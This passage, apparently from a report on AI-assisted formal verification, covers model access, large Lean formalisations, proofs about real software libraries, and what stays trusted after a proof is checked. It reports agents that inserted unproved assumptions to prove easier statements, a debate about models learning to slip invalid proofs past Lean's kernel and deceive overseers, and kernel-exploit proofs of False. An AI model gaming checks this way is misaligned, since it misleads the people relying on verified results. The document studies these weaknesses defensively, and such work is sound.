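Anyone who pays can use a released model through a *public interface*, which takes in text and returns text. That is enough for proofs about ordinary software, because the user already has the code and the specification. *Maestro* (Zhou, 2026) shows what this access allows, using a harness for frontier models that anyone could in principle build. When a proof attempt fails, the agent reports why, and a coordinator that sees the whole proof can correct a false lemma or abandon a bad plan. When a counterexample turns up in a proof about software, the harness sends the program itself back for repair.

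With *early use*, a team can run a model before the public can. Anthropic's staff had this for Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI's had it when they ran an internal version of Astra on the ten problems. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026), the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge also used internal Claude models to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Early use makes harder safety proofs possible sooner, though it does not make new kinds possible. The delay before public release matters if a new model is good at breaking software, since the people defending that software would want to finish their proofs before attackers can rent the model. Anthropic offers outside researchers free or discounted subscriptions, research credits and grants, but does not mention early use among them.

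The *right to train* lets a team change the model. A company might want a prover trained on its private programming language, or a small neural controller trained so that its behaviour is easy to verify. Labs can train all their own models. Outsiders can freely train open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, but can train closed models only in the ways the owner permits.

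Access to *internals* means seeing the parameters and the calculations they produce. A proof about the neural network itself needs this. Suppose $f_\theta$ is a network with parameters $\theta$, and the requirement is that every permitted input in $X$ leads to an output in the acceptable set $S$:

$$\forall x \in X:\ f_\theta(x) \in S$$

The parameters $\theta$ are part of the statement, so nobody can prove it without knowing them or some fact about them. Someone with only a public interface can test the network on any number of inputs, but cannot prove anything about its behavior on the others. A proof for an open-weight model does not help with a closed one, and it no longer applies once further training changes $\theta$.

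A monitor like the one on the water tank avoids the problem. Its theorem has this form:

$$\forall s, a:\ \text{safe}(s) \wedge \text{allow}(s,a) \rightarrow \text{safe}(\text{next}(s,a))$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a$ is an action the AI system proposes, and $\text{next}(s,a)$ is the state that follows. The formula contains no $\theta$, so an outsider could prove it with a rented model and without access to the AI system the monitor will constrain. But only the operator can make sure that every action passes through the monitor, so outsiders would still need the operator's cooperation. They would also need a world model for $\text{next}$, which no kind of model access provides.

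### What outside teams built, and on which models

The most striking result from outside the labs is Axiom's complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, published in October 2026. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, according to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). In 24 days, dozens of agents translated it into 43.1 million lines of Lean, more than three times as many as in the Fermat proof.

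The work began with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press. Agents claimed tasks on GitHub and could hand any missing step to other agents. Early on, some agents added an unproved assumption to a statement and then proved the easier version, which Lean correctly accepted. The article compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy lorries after assuming that its piers are strong enough. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines built on such assumptions. In a safety proof, the added assumption might be the very thing that needs proving, so an outside team would need people or tools able to spot it.

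The agents also found errors in the published mathematics, and Axiom called 34 of the departures from the literature noteworthy. An agent found a counterexample to a step in a 1986 paper, and Axiom consulted two group theory experts before the agents proved the result another way. About 1.2 million lines came from an earlier formalisation project.

It is unclear how far this project was independent of the frontier labs. 机器之心 reports that Axiom used a changing mix of models and did not name them. Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026), writing for Axiom, mention training in-house models, and ZenML says Axiom prefers to start from open-weight models and train them further on Lean proofs. Some of the models could therefore be Axiom's own, but models rented from the labs may have done the hardest parts. The project is good evidence that a firm of about thirty people can organise a huge proof, but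 weaker evidence that it can do so without the labs.

Axiom has had other successes. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that its system solved eight of the twelve Putnam problems by the end of the contest and the other four in the following days. One of the problems took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens. About eight days after the classification, the company released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a 16-million-line version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's prover also ranks first on a public leaderboard for hard formalisation problems hosted by Lean, with 264 solved.

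Harmonic, another start-up, built a prover called Aristotle. Requena and colleagues describe it as a search through proof steps, like AlphaProof's, interspersed with informal reasoning, plus a separate engine for geometry. They do not name an underlying general model. One week's reading list, *Weekly reads* (Alonso, 2026), links to two formalisations of the Poincaré conjecture by academic groups, one from a team at Peking University and one from a group that includes the mathematician Bennett Chow.

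General models have caught up with open-weight provers. Requena and colleagues compare several of these provers with their minimal agent. On PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems, DeepSeek's prover solved 7.1% with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and Goedel Prover V2 solved 13% with up to 184. The minimal agent solved 54.7% in one run of up to 50 rounds of correction. It also solved 66% of a set of advanced algebra problems, while none of the open provers solved more than 3%.

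The minimal agent runs much the same loop as the basic agent in AlphaProof Nexus. It proved about three times as many theorems with Claude models as with Gemini models, largely because Gemini kept importing outdated or nonexistent parts of Lean libraries. An outsider who rents a model is therefore also limited by its weaknesses.

### How long the lead lasts

The price of solving a problem has fallen fast. AlphaProof solved 56.1% of its Putnam problems with up to 500 TPU-days of extra training on each, worth at least $14,400 at the rental prices above. The minimal agent solved nearly the same share of PutnamBench, and its average cost across all its benchmarks was $12.60 a problem, about a thousandfold less within roughly two years. The comparison favors the newer system, because AlphaProof could stop early once it had a proof, the problem sets differ, and the agent could search the web. But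 even if these differences account for a factor of ten, a hundredfold drop remains. Zhou's harness, running on the newer Claude Opus 5, has since solved 669 of PutnamBench's 672 problems.

So the labs' lead in computing power probably does not last long for proofs of a fixed difficulty. Many useful facts about software may be no harder to prove than these contest problems, though large programs are messier. A team that can wait a year or two will pay much less for such proofs.

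Open-weight models still trail the labs' models on the hardest work. Ganesh (2026), in *AIProver*, tested systems on translating research-level theorems and proofs into Lean without changing their meaning, which is close to what writing a specification demands. Further training and an automatically improved harness raised the success rate of Leanstral-1.5, an open-weight model with 119 billion parameters, from 15.7% to 36.7%. That beat Aristotle and every other open-weight system, and fell between OpenAI's Codex, at 34.1%, and Anthropic's Claude Code, at 41.9%. But when Ganesh gave AIProver's tools to those two commercial agents, Codex rose to 62.4% and Claude Code to 79.8%, both larger gains than the open model's.

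The gap is narrower for judging arguments than for producing them. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models grade proofs written in ordinary language, which a kernel cannot check. Small open-weight models came within about ten percentage points of the frontier models' accuracy, but they gave inconsistent verdicts more often and accepted more flawed proofs. With a set of specialised prompts and a vote to decide the verdict, one 35-billion-parameter model matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. An outside group could perhaps use small models in the same way to question a specification, although the paper did not test that.

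Even with better open-weight models and lower prices, the labs would keep one part of their advantage, because they would still control access to their closed models' parameters. Next year's cheap model, which anyone will be able to use, may prove more about a bank's software or a tank's controller than today's best one can. But a proof about the inside of a closed model will still depend on its owner's permission.

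## Proofs about real software: the 123-library study

For decades, the main obstacle to proving things about ordinary software was labour. Engineers could verify an important program, and attackers found verified programs hard to break, but each proof took experts years.

### What the first verified systems cost

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. In 2009 a team in Sydney finished a proof that seL4's C code, a little under 9,000 lines, does what its specification describes. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) cites the team's own account that the proofs took about 10 times as long as designing and writing the kernel, and had more than 20 times as many lines as the C code.

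DARPA, the American military research agency, then tested verified software against real attackers. Its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) put seL4 and other verified components into several vehicles, including an unmanned Boeing helicopter. DARPA gave professional hackers control of one part of the helicopter's computer, but they could not break into the parts that flew the aircraft. The test involved only one design and one team of attackers, though the team started from a better position than most intruders would have.

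Few projects had the resources to do the same. Some programming languages reduce the labour by passing the routine steps of a proof to an automatic solver. Langley finds that this works for simple cases, but that a slightly harder one can keep the solver running for hours, so experienced users end up arranging their code to suit the solver.

Langley expects language models to do better. But proofs still need repair when the code changes, and a very complicated proof can use up the checker's memory.

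### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem applied this kind of automation to 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs reuse, for example to unpack compressed files or read XML documents. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), they did this because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so defenders need ways to prove that code has none.

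All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. To fuzz a library, a programmer first writes a fuzz test, a short program that takes any string of bytes and passes it to the library.

A fuzz test already contains a simple safety requirement, which is that the program should finish without crashing whatever bytes it receives. Fuzzing checks this only for the inputs it tries. Anthropic and Theorem restated it as a theorem about every input below a size limit, which has roughly this form:

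$$\forall b:\ |b| < 64\ \text{MB} \;\rightarrow\; \text{every run of } P \text{ on } b \text{ exits normally}$$

Here $P$ is the compiled program and $b$ is the input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, and attackers often use such errors to take control of a computer. An assertion is a condition the programmer writes into the code, and the program stops if it is false.

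Testing could never establish the theorem. A fuzzer that had tried a billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would not yet have tried every twelve-byte input.

The work on each fuzz test went through these steps:

1. The team expressed the test's expected outcome as a property in the proof assistant Rocq.
2. A compiler turned the test and the library into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly small set of instructions.
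3. Claude wrote a proof that the compiled program has the property, and Rocq's kernel checked it.
4. If the proof failed because the program really could crash, Claude patched the bug and went on with the corrected code.

The proofs are about machine code, so they don't require trusting the compiler. They also don't require rewriting the library in a language designed for verification, which OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes as the main advantage of the approach.

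The drawback of verifying machine code is that the proofs are long. Machine code lacks the variable names, data types and visible loops that help a person follow a program, and the proof has to account for every instruction. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. One line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so these proofs are much longer relative to program size than seL4's were.

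Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports a total of 180 million lines. That is nearly fourteen times the length of the Fermat proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the project at a billion lines, a figure that may include work beyond these theorems. EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks.

Earlier tools could not handle this length. According to a June 2026 presentation from Lean (2026), programs that turn code and its specification into a list of statements to prove had not yet scaled inside proof assistants, whether Rocq or Lean.

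### How a failed proof finds a bug

Suppose a library copies a name from the input into a block of memory with 16 places, numbered 0 to 15. A loop copies one byte at a time into place $i$ and carries on as long as $i \le 16$. To show that the program is memory-safe, the prover has to show that every write lands inside the block:

$$0 \le i \le 16 \;\rightarrow\; 0 \le i \le 15$$

This is false when $i = 16$, so no proof exists. This case is also the bug, because a 17-byte name would overwrite whatever lies just after the block. If the programmer changes the loop's condition to $i < 16$, the statement becomes true and the proof can continue.

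A fuzzer would probably find such a simple mistake within minutes. It has much more trouble finding an overflow that requires several unusual conditions at once, such as a certain pattern of nested elements followed by a length field with one exact value. The proof has to cover every combination, however unlikely.

In the 123-library study, the most useful result was often discovering that a statement being proved was false, which Langley describes as galling after many hours of work. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. They included logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, now listed as CVE-2026-56132. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

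The blockchain developer Category had the same experience when it wanted to prove that any transaction its network accepts can pay its fees when they are due. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes bugs that proof work in Rocq revealed after ordinary AI code review had overlooked them. The main proof took four person-weeks of manual work in July 2025. Category now thinks AI agents could do more than 95% of that work.

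In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 on CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Agents translated its functions into Lean line by line and tested each translation against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. An agent that had not written the translation had to approve the result. By November 2026 the reviewing agents had accepted 4,071 functions, or 16% of the code that needs checking. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which concern ordinary Python code that can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

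Andrews and Zhang proved theorems about Lean copies of the C code, and only testing and review connect those copies to the code that people run. Anthropic and Theorem proved properties of the compiled program itself, so their results don't depend on an accurate copy, but they do depend on an accurate description of the processor.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make a similar distinction in *The proof is in the spec*. In one case they discuss, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits, and got 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say that a run like this does not yet show whether the code is correct. In their view, proofs have become easy enough to produce that the hard part is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

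### What the 239 theorems do not cover

The study's theorems cover 239 entry points, about two per library. An entry point is where one fuzz test calls into the library, and its theorem applies only to code that the test can reach, used the way the test uses it. If a test always opens an image with the default settings, its theorem doesn't cover an app that changes them. The rest of the library may still contain bugs of any kind.

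The theorems also assume a particular computer. EconoTimes describes it as a RISC-V machine with a fixed memory budget and a model of how Linux behaves, running one single-threaded program. The program is "static", meaning that one file contains all the code it needs. Most people run these libraries on x86 processors (usual in PCs and servers) or ARM processors (usual in phones), in programs that load shared libraries as they start. Compiling the same source code for another processor produces different machine code, to which the theorem does not apply.

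Single-threaded execution is a serious restriction for server software. When several threads share memory, one may change a value just after another has checked it, which can cause a failure in a program that is safe with a single thread. OpenNET lists multithreading among the risks the study leaves out, along with loading shared libraries and faulty hardware.

Proofs about concurrent code are possible, at least for small systems. Another Rocq proof from 2026 covers the compiled kernel of xv6, a teaching operating system, on a modelled RISC-V machine with eight processor cores. Its theorem holds however the cores' steps interleave, and even if the power goes off and comes back.

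The 64 MB size limit excludes some known types of bug. For example, a program that stores a length in 32 bits can go wrong when an input exceeds two or four gigabytes.

Where Claude patched a library, the theorem is about the patched version, so it gives no guarantee to anyone still running the old code. Claude could not prove some targets, so 239 is not a success rate. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets, the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, and some previously unreleased trusted components. It has invited others to check them.

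The patches apply more widely than the theorems. A mistake in the source code usually affects every processor, so a fix that Claude made to finish a RISC-V proof also protects phones and servers that install it. For most users, the patches may be the study's main benefit so far.

The theorem's largest omission is correct behaviour. If a fuzz test contains no assertions, a library that returned an empty answer to every input would satisfy the theorem. Ruling out crashes and memory errors prevents many attacks, but a library could still accept a forged signature without crashing.

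Keles is optimistic about formal verification overall, but complains that people use "formally verified" for many different things and says the phrase does not inspire much confidence in a system. The 239 theorems are a good example, because they are valuable but a reader who saw only the word "verified" would greatly overestimate them.

### From not crashing to doing the right thing

Anthropic and Theorem also tried stronger specifications. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's own version of zlib, a common data compression method, conforms to RFC 1950. This public standard defines the format of zlib data, which begins with a header and ends with a checksum for detecting damage. A program that returned nothing for every input would fail this specification.

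Andrews and Zhang point out that Python has a manual but no precise definition, so in practice "Python" means whatever CPython does. According to OpenNET, Claude wrote a Rust interpreter for part of the language, and a proof in the verification tool Verus shows that the interpreter follows a formal description of CPython's behaviour.

The proof cannot show that this description matches the real CPython. To test that, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and roughly 850 programs behaved differently. OpenNET says these were known edge cases. If the proof is sound, the disagreements come from the formal description, so the tests were checking the specification.

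Google DeepMind published work with a more ambitious specification in November 2026. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. Their theorems are about unmodified machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design that phones use.

The proofs concern what an attacker can learn. They cover forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that conversations become private again some time after such a theft. They also cover authentication and the secrecy of the handshake, the exchange in which two devices first agree on a key.

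Chaudhuri and colleagues give two types of proof. In the symbolic proofs, they treat encryption as unbreakable and look for flaws in how the protocol uses it. In the computational proofs, they let the attacker try to break the encryption and put an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard.

An agent wrote the specifications with guidance from people, and other agents then searched for proofs without help. A proof counted only if Lean's kernel accepted it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions. That is about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line, an excellent ratio, but 26,000 lines are still a lot to read compared with the one line of specification that people wrote for Fermat's Last Theorem.

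A newly written program shows how such theorems fare under attack. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, an implementation of zlib in Lean, and one of their main theorems is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x$$

This would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged in both directions, which is one reason conformity to the standard matters. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a tester used Claude to fuzz the program. The 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application's own code. They did reveal two bugs outside what the proofs cover, including one in the runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

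### Proofs for the computers people use

The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 worked on x86, which Anthropic and Theorem had left out. They began in mid-September 2026 and published a first result six weeks later. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes this is the first published proof to cover the whole run of an ordinary 64-bit x86 Linux program built with glibc, the C library that most Linux systems use.

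Part of the difficulty is glibc. Anthropic and Theorem used musl, a much simpler C library. Leip estimates that before its own code starts, a plain C program executes about ten times as many distinct instructions with glibc on x86 as with musl on RISC-V. One of the functions involved is strcmp, which compares two pieces of text. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The version glibc selects for the processor in Zellic's tests has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it for speed.

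The theorem covers every run from the moment Linux loads the program until it exits, and guarantees that any run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. It doesn't rule out a crash during glibc's start-up, but it restricts what the program may do in that case. It assumes a specific processor model, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. Like the RISC-V proofs, it is limited to static, single-threaded programs.

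So far, Zellic and V12 have a model of the machine and a few proofs about particular programs, which cover far less than the 123-library study. But most of the effort went into things that later proofs can reuse. Another x86 model, Kraken, is being built in Lean. According to Lean's presentation, Kraken is for sequential software that uses only common registers and memory, and the project began after a hackathon with Google in December 2025.

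Others avoid the problem of different processors by proving things about source code. Google's Anneal does this for the programming language Rust. Rust's compiler already rules out memory errors, except in sections marked "unsafe", where it assumes the code is safe. Anneal lets the programmer prove that it is. Anneal can't verify some code, such as assembly language or functions written in C. The programmer has to describe how that code behaves, and Anneal assumes this description is correct when it verifies the Rust code that calls it.

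A theorem about Rust source code can apply on both a phone and a server if the compiler is correct for both. A theorem about machine code doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, but it holds only for one compiled program on one type of processor. A company that ships the same program for many devices may prefer theorems about source code, while one that controls its own hardware may prefer theorems about machine code.

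Microsoft also works from source code. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company verifies new code in its cryptographic library. Its engineers turn the published standard for an algorithm into a formal specification, and a tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. AI agents help prove that the translated code matches the specification. As with zlib, the specification starts from a document that experts had already agreed on.

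### How much of the work AI can do alone

Before the 123-library study, Theorem tested whether AI could verify software when the specification came from the source itself. The task in Theorem's *lf-lean* is to translate all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook written in Rocq, into Lean and prove that each translation is faithful. The original text determines what a faithful translation is, so nobody has to write a separate specification for each statement.

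Frontier models completed 97% of the statements without help. People then solved six extremely hard ones in about two person-days, and the models finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years to do the whole job, but it sells this kind of work, so its estimate may be too high. Textbook exercises are also smaller and tidier than the code in most products, though the 123-library study has since applied the same idea to real libraries, using fuzz tests in place of the textbook.

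Verification has produced fewer results where someone has to state what each function should do. In a public campaign to verify Rust's standard library, which offered contributors cash rewards, an automatic tool generated 16,748 checks for certain classes of undefined behaviour (operations whose results the language does not define), and 11,970 passed. The campaign verified only 989 functions, manually or automatically, against a contract, which is a formal statement of what a function requires and delivers.

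AI can write such statements too. In another experiment from 2026, an agent received the requirements for a program that imitates a simple RISC-V processor with 47 instructions. Within 30 minutes, and with no human help, it wrote a specification, an implementation and proofs in Rocq, and turned the result into 2,848 lines of C++. The program passed all 265 of its tests and ran for 12 hours of fuzzing without crashing. But a language model also wrote the tests, so the specification and the tests could share a misreading of the requirements, and the proof would still be valid.

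## What must still be trusted after a machine has checked a proof

A proof assistant can show that a theorem follows from its assumptions. Anyone who relies on the theorem also relies on several things that the proof does not establish, which together form its trusted base. In order from the reader down to the machine, they are:

1. *The statement.* It may differ from what its author meant.
2. *The definitions.* A term in the statement, such as "prime" or "overflow", may cover more or fewer cases than readers expect.
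3. *The axioms.* These are the assumptions that every proof may use, and they might contradict each other.
4. *The kernel.* A bug may let an invalid proof through.
5. *The compiler.* It may turn the kernel, or a verified program, into machine code that behaves differently from the source.
6. *The hardware.* A chip may do something that the model of it leaves out.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

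In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard published a guide on the Xena blog to what "checked in Lean" means. It includes a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

$$\forall a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\ n \ge 3 \rightarrow a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

In Lean, the natural numbers $\mathbb{N}$ include zero. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 0 and $n$ is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement only has to be well formed to compile. The mistake would surface when someone tried to prove the statement and could not.

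A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the author remembers to require positive numbers but types $a$ in place of $b$:

$$a^n + a^n \ne c^n$$

This statement is true and easy to prove, since it only means that the $n$th root of 2 is not a fraction. A prover would soon find a proof and the kernel would accept it, even though the statement covers only the case where $a$ and $b$ are equal.

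Any mathematician who knows Lean could spot either slip in a single line. Checking hundreds of results at once is harder, as mathematicians found in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. According to Buzzard, the withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

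Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code. In about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, not that it stated their main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete. He has no reason to think that the remaining results would fail his tests, but nobody has run the tests on many of them yet.

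A web page can also overstate what the Lean file behind it proves, and someone buying "verified" software will probably read only the page. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the site applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved.

### Definitions that few people have read

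Even a short statement may rely on a lot of code. Buzzard gives the example of a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. This version needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary definitions.

The statement of Axiom's classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library of more than 250,000 lines. These include the definitions of all the sporadic groups, the exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks by far the best evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem.

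This is good evidence because the theorem gives a complete list. If the agents had defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. The argument fails for a definition that is too broad. If "sporadic" accidentally covered every finite simple group, the classification would be true by definition.

Safety requirements are vulnerable to this kind of mistake. If an engineer defines an overflow of the 100-litre tank as a level above 1,000 litres, the controller becomes easier to prove safe, and a successful proof does not reveal the error.

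Definitions can also leave out cases that nobody has thought of. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces:

$$V - E + F = 2$$

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so it fits Euler's formula, which says that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside gives 4. Euler had assumed solids without holes or cavities, and mathematicians took another hundred years to find a definition that excluded the exceptions.

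People can review definitions. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a theorem behind a major result in quantum computing theory. The human team and one of the theorem's original authors then read the main statement and every definition it uses, down to Lean's built-in terms. They checked for weakened conclusions and unintended assumptions, which the kernel cannot detect.

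### What a list of axioms leaves out

A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends checking that the list includes no axioms other than three specific ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second picks an element from any non-empty type. The third lets mathematicians treat different expressions as the same object, as they do with ½ and 2/4.

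If a proof depends on an unfinished one, the list includes the placeholder "sorry" as an extra axiom, even though Lean's editor may mark the theorem as proved. The list also includes an extra axiom when a proof uses native evaluation, in which compiled code does a calculation and the kernel accepts the answer without repeating it. The reader must then also trust the compiler.

However, the list does not include assumptions written into the theorem. A theorem such as "if the sensor is exact, the tank never overflows" may use only the three standard axioms even though its assumption about the sensor is false. Someone has to read the statement to find such assumptions.

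### The kernel bug of July 2026

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem passed both Lean's official kernel and the independent kernel nanoda, but a false proof had passed both six weeks earlier.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what happened. Leonardo de Moura created Lean and is chief architect of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", the statement that has no valid proof. Since anything follows from False, a kernel with this bug could be made to accept any theorem at all.

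The bug was in how the kernel handled *nested inductive types*. An inductive type is a kind of data defined by the ways to build it. It is nested if it refers to itself inside another type, as when a tree is a label and a list of smaller trees. Before checking a nested type, the kernel replaces the nested part with a simpler auxiliary type.

Some types take parameters, such as the kind of item a list contains. A parameter that played no part in building the data disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. Someone could therefore hide an ill-typed expression there, one that breaks the rules for combining expressions, and use it to derive False.

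Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the software that processes source code checks the parameter before it reaches the kernel. The false proof used metaprogramming, code that builds Lean expressions, to send the type directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura argues that an attacker could send expressions directly to the kernel in other ways, so the kernel has to reject bad expressions itself.

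Nanoda did check the hidden parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. It did not verify the name of a data structure's type in expressions that extract a field from that structure. The false proof hid such an expression in the place that the official kernel did not check. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the Lean one, but the version that accepted the false proof predated the fix. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

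De Moura identifies two different bugs, so his account of nanoda's failure is more convincing than DeMillo and Lipton's explanation, "shared architectural blind spots". Their explanation does fit a third checker, lean4lean, which had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied the design of that part. Independent checkers help only to the extent that their code is independent, and only if people use the current versions.

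Lean's developers released a fix one hour after receiving the report. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped them search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. They found and fixed several more mistakes, all of which nanoda would have caught.

So far, the main danger has been people who look for bugs on purpose. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. He works at the Lean FRO, so he has an interest in the software's reputation, but he would also hear about most cases. The Lean manual is more cautious and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious.

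*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between Max, who has about eight years' experience with formal methods, and Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms. Max wins if, within a year of September 2026, an AI-generated proof of a significant result passes the comparator and survives at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone finds a flaw, either in Lean or in the statement.

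Max argues that training by trial and error regularly produces models that cheat, and that labs have strong financial reasons to train on Lean. A model that learned to get invalid proofs past the kernel and deceive the people watching it could be dangerous in other settings. Thomas also expects cheating but thinks the Lean community would catch it quickly, because every proof must pass through a plain exported file that experts can examine without running the AI's code. Thomas admits having thought less about misleading statements, the weakness that matters most for safety requirements.

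### A kernel with a proof of its own

A proof checker is a program, so people can prove things about it too. In October 2026, Lean began to ship with con-leche, the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and has a proof of consistency. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

Breitner had first asked Claude, on 30 July, for a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it went along. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use because it had to build and carry so many extra proofs. Con-leche avoids this extra work because its proof covers the checking procedure once and for all.

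The theorem about con-leche is that every collection of definitions and proofs it accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each type corresponds to a set and each expression to a member of its type's set. False corresponds to the empty set, so it can have no proof. If the theorem holds and the compiled program follows the procedure, an ill-typed expression like the one in the Collatz disproof cannot lead con-leche to accept a proof of False.

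The theorem assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. An assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. It is much less worrying than the risk of a programming mistake, since a contradiction in set theory would undermine most of mathematics.

Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof of con-leche, which is meant to protect people from bugs in that same kernel. A kernel bug would matter here only if Claude's proof happened to exploit it, and anyone can check the proof again with other kernels.

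Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. The Lean community used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

### Compilers, chips and large computers

A proof about con-leche's source code doesn't cover the compiler or the runtime, and a runtime bug can let a bogus proof pass even when the kernel's logic is correct. Trail of Bits published a bogus Fermat proof that exploited such a bug in how Lean extracted a piece of text from an extremely distant position.

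To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove, with the tool Aeneas, that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. Con-ron uses a different compiler and runtime, so the same bug is very unlikely to affect both. A single command now checks a proof with four kernels besides the official one. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory.

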